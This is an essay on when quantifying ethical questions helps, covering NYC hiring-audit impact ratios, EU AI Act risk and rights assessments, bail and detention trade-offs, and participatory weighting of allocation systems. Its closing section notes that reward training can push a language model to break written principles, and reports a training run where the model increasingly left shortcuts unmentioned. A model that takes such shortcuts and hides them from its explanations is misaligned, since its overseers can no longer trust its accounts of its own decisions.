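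Rakova and colleagues describe several cases in which an organisation created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models it was about to release. The volunteers' findings led to this change where general appeals to fairness had not. Rakova and colleagues also cite *Gender Shades*, an outside audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis systems on different groups of people, and note that such audits have sometimes led companies to change their products.

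Staff also found ways to persuade people without metrics. One interviewee in Rakova and colleagues' study took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out about a problem. Kate, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. A single vivid example can be enough to make someone look into a problem, though numbers may be more useful than a screenshot for showing that it is widespread.

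It is hard to say how much difference the metrics themselves make, because only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments. This research is much better at recording what staff think of metrics than at testing what metrics change. Organisations also do not always act on findings. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

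A metric is more likely to matter if somebody can act on it. Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues organised recommended giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a project. With that power, an employee who finds that a hiring model rejects twice as many qualified women as qualified men can stop its release, instead of only reporting the figure to a product manager whose bonus may depend on releasing the model on time.

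Outside pressure can strengthen her position. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees most often said that bad publicity had made their organisations act, and some also mentioned legal compliance. But one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees found the law so unclear that she struggled to argue that her company had to do anything in particular.

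## What does the law ask organisations to measure?

New York City's rule on hiring software requires employers to publish a specified ratio and update it every year, which may appeal to ethics workers who find the law unclear. European law more often requires an organisation to make a judgement about people's rights and be ready to defend it. This gives ethics workers more grounds for argument, but the law rarely specifies which number is good enough.

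### New York's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for differences by sex and race within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

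The main result of the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

The city's rules include an invented example, part of which looks like this:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
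| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The auditor compares racial groups, and separately compares combinations of race and sex. For black applicants, the ratio is 43.6/51.7, or 0.84.

People usually judge this ratio by the 80% rule of thumb, known in American employment law as the four-fifths rule. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has generally treated a ratio below 80% as evidence of disproportionate harm to a group, though Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, stress that the rule is not the legal test for discrimination. New York adopted the ratio without the threshold. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might lose a discrimination case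 under another law.

The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. If the tool in the table had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio for that group would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. The city therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, but the audit may then contain no ratio for the groups with the fewest applicants.

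For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the score the employer requires. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, 18 men and 2 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11, but the audit does not have to include it.

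The federal rules behind the ratio may soon change. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes the agency's proposal to end the reports that employers must file on the demographics of their staff. New York's law takes its list of racial groups from those reports, so the city might have to write its own.

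### How many employers complied?

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. An employer has to publish an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A firm that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a CV 30% each, needs an audit. If it used the same software but gave the score 33%, the CV 33% and the interview 34%, it would not need one. Outsiders cannot see these weights, so they cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call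 "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The law allows fines of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

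The city did little to find such cases. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the responsible department. It also reports that the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones in the same audits.

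Much of this can be fixed, and the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). More inspectors could find missing audits and mistakes in the published ones. But they would still have to accept that a firm whose software has a stated weight of 33% needs no audit, unless they could show that its managers gave the software more weight in practice.

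### What do the published ratios show?

The published results look better or worse depending on whether one counts individual impact ratios or whole audits. Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of 386 impact ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

Almost all the ratios can pass the four-fifths test even when more than half the audits contain a failure, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and fourteen for combinations of the two. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one failure. The second collection is also larger and more recent, which may explain some of the difference between the findings.

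Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The city's own example mentions 250 applicants of unknown race or sex. If all of them were black, the selection rate for black applicants could be as low as 170/640 if the tool rejected them all, or as high as 420/640 if it selected them all. Their impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, instead of 0.84.

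If every unknown applicant belonged to one group, which is very unlikely, 70% of the ratios Gerchick and colleagues examined could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants instead had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure would fall to 28%. That is still far more than the share of published ratios that were below 0.8, so an employer with many unknown applicants should not treat a ratio of 0.84 as reassuring.

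When an employer has too few records of real applicants, the city permits an audit to use "test data" instead, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In at least one case, the auditor used a computer to generate applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to produce similar results for every group, however biased the actual tool is.

Better rules could correct much of this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive and a standard format, among other changes. The city could also require auditors to use the score employers actually require. An outsider could then verify, for example, that a tool selected women at 84% of the rate for men. But the audit would still not have to address whether 84% is acceptable for the job or whether the tool selects people who can do it.

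### Can a right have a probability and a severity?

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act covers more than differences between groups. It applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and welfare. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, and reduce them as far as is technically feasible. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it chooses in advance.

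The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Safety engineers often multiply the two. If a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an injury that keeps someone off work for 20 days, the expected loss is 0.002 working days a year.

*The EU AI Act* (2023), a paper by the legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, argues that the methods of product safety law are a poor fit for fundamental rights. One difficulty is that an organisation may interfere with a right on purpose. Suppose a welfare office has software read the bank statements of all 50,000 claimants. The probability that it interferes with their privacy is 1. A court would ask whether the office has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and whether it could achieve that aim with less intrusion. More data on the software's error rate would help the court answer only some of these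 questions.

Multiplying probability by severity also leaves out who bears the risk. If the office wrongly refuses 100 claims, the product may be the same whether the 100 people come from every part of the city or from one ethnic minority, though in the second case the office may also have discriminated. A small enough probability can also make any violation look minor, which people who regard some rights as absolute will reject.

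Some of these objections have good replies. "Combination" need not mean multiplication, so a provider could report the probability, severity and distribution of harm separately. European data protection law already requires organisations to consider the likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights. Judges also compare degrees of interference, and would normally treat reading one month's bank statements as less serious than reading ten years' worth. Claudio Novelli and colleagues have proposed combining estimates of risk under the Act with a proportionality test, which assesses whether an interference is justified by what it achieves.

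Probability seems to suit accidents better than policies. A provider can usefully estimate how often its software will wrongly stop someone's benefits, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 is clearly better than 1 in 100. But if a benefits office intends to read everyone's bank statements, it needs to give a reason why this should be allowed.

### What is an acceptable remaining risk?

Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after the provider has reduced it "is judged to be acceptable". Suppose a company sells software to detect exam cheating, and it wrongly flags 50 of every 50,000 honest students. If the company can feasibly reduce this to 20, it should. It then has to decide whether 20 is acceptable.

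"Acceptable" might mean below a limit the company set earlier, as low as engineers can manage, or small compared with the benefit of catching cheats. It might also mean that someone could justify the risk to the 20 students. Whether anyone could depends on what the university does next, since a conversation with a tutor is very different from expulsion, and the company may not know which will follow. The company also makes the first judgement about a product it wants to sell, although a regulator can later disagree.

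Technical standards may settle part of this. If a provider follows an official European standard, regulators will presume that it has met the corresponding requirement. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). A standard might specify how the exam company should estimate the number of wrongly accused students, but it would be more controversial for a committee of technical experts to decide how many students a university may wrongly accuse.

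### Who has to assess the effect on rights?

Article 27 gives a separate duty to some deployers, the organisations that use a system. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, they must write a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do to them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployers then report the results to a regulator.

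A city that wanted to revive a model like Smart Check would have to write such an assessment, but a private retailer using software to choose shop assistants generally would not. New York's law does cover this kind of employer.

The assessment does not have to contain a fairness metric or a total score, just as the American order let agencies consider dignity without pricing it. A regulator can easily check that the document exists and covers every heading, and can compare it with what happens later. If a city promised that trained staff would carefully review every flagged application, records showing that they spend two minutes on each would be good evidence that the oversight is not working. But two cities could honestly describe the same risks and reach opposite decisions about whether to proceed, and the regulator would have to compare their reasons.

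The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed developers, sellers and users of AI for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers areas such as asylum, education and employment. FRA warns that the EU AI Act's broad definitions of AI and high risk could create loopholes. New York's experience makes this warning more credible, because an organisation that decides its system falls outside the definition may never produce the document others would need to question that decision.

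Neither Article 9 nor Article 27 applies yet, so nobody can say how well these assessments work. Both were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation adopted in May. European Parliament Research gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and welfare, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 27 covers only the Annex III uses, so it will apply from the earlier date. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only bought itself time.

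### Why European judges have no fixed threshold

European equality law already applies to decisions made with AI. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that developers cannot turn this law into a fixed test. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a difference has to be to matter, and whether the organisation had a good enough reason for it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call this approach "contextual equality".

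A British case shows how the law can leave room for judgement about statistics. Workers once needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The ratio of these rates is 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But the condition excluded 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to be without protection. In 1999 the European Court of Justice said the gap did not appear large enough to suggest discrimination, but that a smaller gap could if it lasted a long time. A program that tested only for a ratio below 0.8 could not take that duration into account.

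Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want judges to have better statistics. They propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the people an organisation rejects with its share of the people it accepts. The measure then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way. In this invented example, a firm uses the same software for two kinds of job.

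| Job | Applicants | Accepted | Women among the accepted | Women among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 100 men, 20 women | 50 men, 10 women | 17% | 17% |
| Administrative | 20 men, 100 women | 2 men, 10 women | 83% | 83% |
| Both | 120 men, 120 women | 52 men, 20 women | 28% | 60% |

Overall, women make up 60% of the rejected applicants and only 28% of the accepted ones. The disparity disappears within each kind of job because most women applied for the jobs with fewer places. In New York, where auditors may pool data from different jobs, the published impact ratio for women could be 0.38.

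The table does not show whether it is right to analyse the jobs separately. If women freely chose administrative work, the separate figures may be the fairer comparison. If the firm's recruiters steered them away from technical jobs, those figures would hide the discrimination. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell would give the court the statistic as a starting point and let the judge decide what else matters.

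Their argument is convincing as an account of European law, but "cannot" is a little strong, because parliaments could replace the judges' discretion with a fixed ratio. Companies would then benefit from knowing whether a product was lawful before releasing it, but a court could no longer treat a brief gap of 10 points differently from one that had lasted for 20 years. Under the present system, a company can reduce the uncertainty by calculating several comparisons and recording why it chose one, though a judge may still choose another.

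### The right to contest a decision

European data protection law gives individuals a right that does not depend on how their group fares. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation generally may not make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone solely by automated means. Exceptions include decisions that the person has explicitly consented to or that a contract requires, but in both cases the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In Bovens's terms, the organisation then has to answer to someone, although the first reviewer may be its own employee.

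The word "solely" creates a problem like the one in New York. A lender could have an employee approve each of the software's decisions and claim that a human made them. The European Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Someone still has to establish how strongly the lender relied on the score, and figures can help. If a bank rejected 998 of the 1,000 applicants with the lowest scores, it probably relied on the scores heavily, unless other evidence about those applicants was equally bad.

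In 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that such a customer is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. An exact formula can be less useful to her than being told, for example, that the system treated her frequent changes of address as a sign of risk, because she could then reply that she moves for work.

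A regulator can check whether a company told people about this right and whether the reviewer had the power to change the result. These checks don't settle whether frequent moves are a good reason to refuse someone a phone contract. The customer and the company can argue about that, and a court can decide if they can't agree.

### Auditors before standards

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

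In January, it should be easy to verify whether each company has an auditor but much harder to say what a good audit would be. Without a common standard, an auditor can check that a company followed its own procedures, such as having the safety team review a model before its release. A company with weak procedures could pass more easily than one with demanding ones. The standards could prevent this by stating what a review must cover and which models need one. If they let each company decide which models count, outsiders may again be unable to tell whether a company without an audit broke its promise or never had to do one.

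## When does quantifying an ethical question help?

Outsiders struggle to check whether a promise has been kept if nobody has written down what would break it. Decisions about individuals are similarly hard to check when an employer can justify almost any choice as hiring "the most qualified applicant", or a social worker as acting in the "best interests of the child". *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes advantages and drawbacks of such vague standards. They let people consider circumstances that no rule anticipated, and vague wording is sometimes all that a majority of legislators will accept. But they also leave important choices to people whom few others can supervise, and whose biases may then have more influence.

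### Bias that nobody measures

Suppose a firm's managers reject a job applicant and she suspects discrimination. The managers may lie about their reasons, or they may not know them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites psychological research in which people made up explanations for their choices afterwards. Software leaves better evidence. Investigators may not be able to predict what it will do by reading the code, but they can run it again with one fact about the applicant changed, which they can't do with a manager.

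She can also examine each choice that went into the software. If women get lower scores, the cause might be the outcome the firm chose to predict, the facts it supplied about applicants, or an inequality that arose long before anyone applied. A firm that predicts total hours worked instead of sales per hour may put mothers at a disadvantage, and its records will show that choice if it kept them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues want the law to make firms store the training data and every component of the software, and warn that without safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect.

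Measurement can expose bias in human decisions too. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) studied 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Analysts usually adjust such figures for everything the officers recorded, which here reduces the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points. But this adjustment treats every recorded reason as a legitimate ground for frisking, including reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race and were poor predictors of whether someone had a weapon.

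Jung and colleagues instead estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon and found that Black and Hispanic people were about 15 percentage points more likely to be frisked than white people with the same estimated chance. The estimates are uncertain because police learned who had a weapon only among the people they frisked, but the gap stayed large even when the researchers allowed for big errors. The method also assumes that only the risk of a weapon can justify a frisk. That assumption is easy to defend, but it would be harder to name a single legitimate aim in hiring.

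Writing a model can also start a useful argument about what a word means. Abebe and colleagues point out that some bail software counts a missed court hearing as a "risk", although people often miss hearings because they have no transport or mistake the date. The law is concerned with defendants who will flee or hurt someone. A defence lawyer can object to the software's definition much more easily than to a judge's private idea of who seems risky, because somebody had to write the software's definition down.

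### The bail simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that software could improve on unaided judgement. The study used New York bail data to predict what defendants would do if released, then simulated a policy of jailing those with the highest predicted risk. In one simulation, the policy cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, writes elsewhere that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

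The main difficulty was that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly solved this by using the nearly random way in which courts assign cases to judges. When a strict judge and a lenient judge see similar defendants, the behaviour of those whom only the lenient judge would release shows roughly how the additional defendants jailed by the strict judge would have behaved. Judges may also care about outcomes the model does not predict, such as violent crime, but the simulated policies reduced violent crime as well. The largest remaining assumption is that courts would follow the ranking. There is reason to doubt this, because Kentucky's judges responded to risk scores differently from county to county.

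Even if every assumption in the simulation holds, a court still has to decide how many people to jail. Suppose a city jails 1,000 defendants, and those it releases commit 400 crimes. Taking the two maximum figures at face value, the city could keep jailing 1,000 people and have about 301 crimes, or jail 581 and still have 400. The first policy jails 419 more people and prevents 99 more crimes. The city can see that both policies improve on its current one without weighing liberty against crime, but to choose between them it has to decide whether preventing one crime is worth jailing about four more people.

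### Crime or jail?

American law allows a court to detain someone before trial if the government's interest in safety "outweighs" that person's interest in liberty, but does not explain how to weigh them. To try to compare these interests, the legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending some time in jail. They did not ask how much money people would pay to avoid each harm, because a rich person would pay more than a poor one to escape the same harm. They had people imagine both harms happening to themselves so that respondents could not discount a prisoner's suffering as someone else's.

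| Crime | Time in jail that the median respondent considered equally bad |
|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day |
| Robbery | 3 days |
| Serious assault | 1 month |

The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* reports that nearly a third of the respondents said they or a loved one had been in jail, and another third said they or a loved one had been the victim of a crime. Both groups' median answers were almost the same as the overall medians.

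On these figures, jailing someone for a month does as much harm as a serious assault. Jail would therefore prevent as much harm as it causes only if the person were certain to commit such an assault during that month. For two weeks in jail, the probability would have to be about 50%. Stevenson and Mayson compare this with a study of COMPAS, the software in the Florida dispute. Even in its highest risk group, only 2.5% of defendants were rearrested for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence. They conclude that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people whom it is right to detain on this basis.

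The conclusion holds if either of two assumptions is changed, but might not if both are. The first is that every violent offence leads to an arrest. If only one in four did, the true rate would be 10%, and jail would still do ten times as much harm as it prevented. The second is that every violent offence is a serious assault. If one in 100 were a murder, and people considered a murder as bad as 1,000 months in jail, the average offence would be about as bad as 11 months, still far less than 40. With both changes, ten months of jail would prevent an offence as bad as 11 months, and detention would be just about justified for this group. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that "no existing tool" depends on how people rate the rarest and worst crimes.

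In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson, Mayson, Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth acknowledge other limits. The survey leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods, people may be bad at imagining jail, and it is unclear whose answers should count. Bambauer and Roth used the same method to study prison sentences and found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison.

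### Do numbers favour efficiency over rights?

Here cost-benefit analysis gave a strong argument for liberty, although its critics often fear that it will sacrifice rights to efficiency. American jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day, and Stevenson and Mayson suspect that officials have been quietly discounting the harm to them, perhaps because they are disproportionately black, brown and poor. If so, officials were giving that harm less weight than the survey respondents did. As with the break-even figure for accessible toilets, the comparison is most persuasive when the costs and benefits differ greatly.

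The result does not establish a right, though. The same method would justify jailing many more people if predictions became much better, or if jails became so comfortable that people thought a month in jail no worse than a burglary. Someone who believes that a court may never imprison a person for a crime he has not committed would still object just as strongly. Stevenson and Mayson adopt the law's cost-benefit test without endorsing it, and their argument works best against officials who accept that test. A person who thinks liberty and safety have no common scale can still use the argument to show those officials that their policy fails the test.

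### Priority categories

An organisation can also use numbers without scoring each individual. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to broad groups such as health workers and older people. Narayanan thinks this policy was notably good at serving several values at once. People could also see which group they belonged to and argue about the order of the groups. A model that scored everyone would have needed a single objective that combined protecting the frail, rewarding those who took risks for others and preventing deaths.

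Categories still require a principle, and *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes three principles that institutions commonly use. In an invented example, three patients need the same organ, and doctors rate each patient's welfare from 0 to 10.

| Patient | Without the organ | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 9 | 6 |
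| Carla | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Ana has the greatest need, Carla would be best off afterwards, and Ben would gain most. Battlefield medicine usually favours patients like Ben. Organ allocation often favours the sickest, even when this lowers the total benefit, partly because people do not want to live in a society that might abandon them. Better predictions would make the table more accurate, but the hospital would still have to choose which column to use.

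Categories are crude, and relying on them can lead to avoidable deaths. Narayanan cites a study that argued that giving scarce vaccine to the most socially active people, instead of the oldest, would save vastly more lives. That policy might reward recklessness and leave frail people exposed, but officials who reject it should know how many more lives it could save. Categories are also unfair near their cutoffs. If priority starts at 65, a healthy 65-year-old goes ahead of a 64-year-old with damaged lungs. Officials could add an exception for lung disease, then one for diabetes, but after enough exceptions they would have rebuilt the individual score. Das adds that locally fair decisions can together harm a particular group. A single man with no children might reasonably come last for a shelter bed, a flat and a food parcel, and end up with nothing.

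### Letting people choose the weights

The people a system affects can help set its weights. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, must decide which of several hundred organisations receives each donation of food. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes how a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees helped build a system for this. Many compared up to 100 pairs of options. A computer used their answers to model each person's preferences, and the models predicted people's choices with about 90% accuracy.

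When a donation arrives, each participant's model in the WeBuildAI system ranks the possible recipients. The system then combines the rankings by the Borda rule, according to *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026). With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Suppose three people rank a nearby pantry first, a pantry in a poorer district second and a church third, while two people rank the pantry in the poorer district first, the church second and the nearby pantry third. The nearby pantry gets 6 points and the one in the poorer district gets 7, so the food goes to the poorer district, although the nearby pantry would have won a simple majority vote. Participants therefore need a say in how the system combines their views, as well as a chance to express them.

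*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a procedure for dividing a public budget in which citizens vote on how much of the money should follow individual votes and how much should go towards shared aims. They also vote on the weight of each aim. The algorithm runs only after they have set these figures.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried something similar for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another patient in the same position, and software searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and arbitrary details of the software can determine which is chosen. The researchers asked 100 people which patient characteristics should count. The most common answers were age, drinking and other habits that affect health, and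 general health. Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. They preferred a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of the comparisons that included one, an otherwise similar 70-year-old in 56%, and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission in 44%.

The researchers turned these choices into weights but used them only to break ties, so nobody's age or drinking could reduce the number of transplants. In simulations, the exact weights hardly mattered as long as the order of the patients stayed the same. But the weights significantly raised or lowered the chances of patients and donors with hard-to-match blood types. Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. A real exchange would have to consult doctors, policymakers and patients instead of online workers.

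One problem is that people change their minds. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People were almost perfectly consistent in easy cases, but in controversial ones they changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average, and more often when they found a decision difficult. A survey that asks each question once may therefore record answers that people would soon change, especially on controversial questions, where designers most need guidance.

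Asking repeatedly would help with that but not with prejudice. Das recalls a Seattle committee that decided who would receive dialysis in the 1960s and relied heavily on its members' ideas of social worth, including economic status. A computer could have learned those preferences very accurately.

### Indicators that nobody adds up

Another approach is to report several measures without combining them. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (Lee, Floridi and Singh, 2020) proposes "Key Ethics Indicators", which are meant to help decision-makers judge whether an algorithm fits their values more fully than a single fairness metric can. A court choosing a bail policy might look at a table like this one, which uses invented figures.

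| Policy | People jailed | Violent offences | Missed hearings | Racial gap in jailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 1,000 | 40 | 300 | 9 points |
| Policy A | 600 | 40 | 290 | 7 points |
| Policy B | 1,000 | 30 | 230 | 8 points |

The court can reject its present practice without weighting the measures, because policy A is at least as good on every measure and better on three. It cannot choose between A and B this way, because A jails 400 fewer people and has a smaller racial gap, while B has ten fewer violent offences and 60 fewer missed hearings. The judges have to decide which differences matter more, and publishing the table at least lets others see what they gave up.

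The method becomes less useful as the panel grows. If two policies are equally likely to be ahead on each of two unrelated measures, the first has a one in four chance of being ahead on both. With ten measures, the chance is about one in 1,000, so the court could rarely use the panel to choose between them. It could also defend almost any policy by pointing to the measure on which that policy does best. Stating in advance which measures matter most would reduce this danger, but it would bring the court closer to using weights again.

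Even a modest panel of measures can distort behaviour if everybody focuses on one figure. Abebe and colleagues say this happened with the four-fifths rule. It began as a guideline for diagnosing possible discrimination, but some practitioners now treat it as a target and neglect other kinds of bias.

### Discretion with recorded reasons

Sometimes the best decision depends on something that no list includes. Narayanan retells the story of a Facebook moderator who found a photograph of a black child in a white family, with a caption about how every home needs a pet. The picture showed no animal. She thought the post was plainly racist but could not persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and the caption together. Organisations give staff discretion so they can handle such cases.

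Bail software works this way in many courts, where a judge sees a recommendation and may override it. Narayanan reports that judges often do so for moral reasons the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. But in one study he cites, only 10% of judges predicted better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges seemed to have information the software lacked. Some of the others may have accepted a higher risk because a defendant was only 18. If so, their worse predictions do not prove they were wrong.

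Recorded reasons help tell such cases apart. Suppose the software recommends jail for 200 white and 200 black defendants under 21, all with similar charges and records. If judges cite youth to release 60 of the white defendants but only 30 of the black ones, the court has found a problem that the number of overrides alone would not reveal. A defendant who loses can also use the recorded reason in an appeal. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that, without a record, a person's use of a proxy may exist only in their mind, and that examining people through testimony and bias tests almost certainly costs more than examining a model.

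A recorded reason may not be the real one, however, since people often explain their choices after making them. A judge who must fill in a box 20 times a day may also start to write the same sentence each time. If writing a good reason adds ten minutes to each of 5,000 overrides a year, the court needs over 800 extra hours. Narayanan thinks that a slightly more accurate model may not be worth having if it makes human oversight and appeals much more expensive.

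### Can a language model apply written principles instead?

A language model can read instructions in ordinary words, such as "do not penalise a career gap caused by caring for a relative", and explain how they apply to a particular applicant's letter. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. Such written instructions may avoid only part of the trouble with objective functions. Risse (2025), in *Reflections on Kaplan's Chapter II*, warns that people who use mathematics to make decisions may lose critical context and may assume that every objective can be traded for any other. A model that reads an applicant's whole letter can avoid much of the loss of context, but the assumption that all objectives can be traded can return during training.

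Developers commonly train language models by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to score higher. Suppose a useful answer earns 1 point and an answer that breaks a principle loses 10. A change to the model would raise the share of useful answers from 80% to 82% but also cause it to break the principle once in every 1,000 answers. The added usefulness raises the average score by 0.02 and the violations lower it by 0.01, so training would push the model towards the change, even if the written principle allows no exceptions. A penalty above 20 points would prevent this. By setting the penalty, the developer decides how much added usefulness outweighs a violation, although this trade-off appears in neither the principle nor the model's explanations. A separate check could block some of the bad answers, but someone would still have to decide how many good answers it may block by mistake.

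Organisations also use scores to decide whether a model is good enough. A welfare office might test one on 1,000 old appeals and find that it agrees with experienced reviewers on 970. The other 30 might be random slips, or they might include nearly all the appeals with unusual circumstances, which were the office's reason for wanting a model that could read written appeals. Someone has to read those 30 to find out, and may conclude that the model was right and the reviewers were wrong.

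Nobody can look up the weight a language model gives to a career gap, as they could with a simple formula. The model's explanation may not reveal the real basis for its decision either. In Google's small training run on Gemini 4 Argon, for example, the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose. But the office can test the model in a way that is impossible with a human official, by submitting the same appeal 100 times with different names or reordered paragraphs and counting how often the decision changes.

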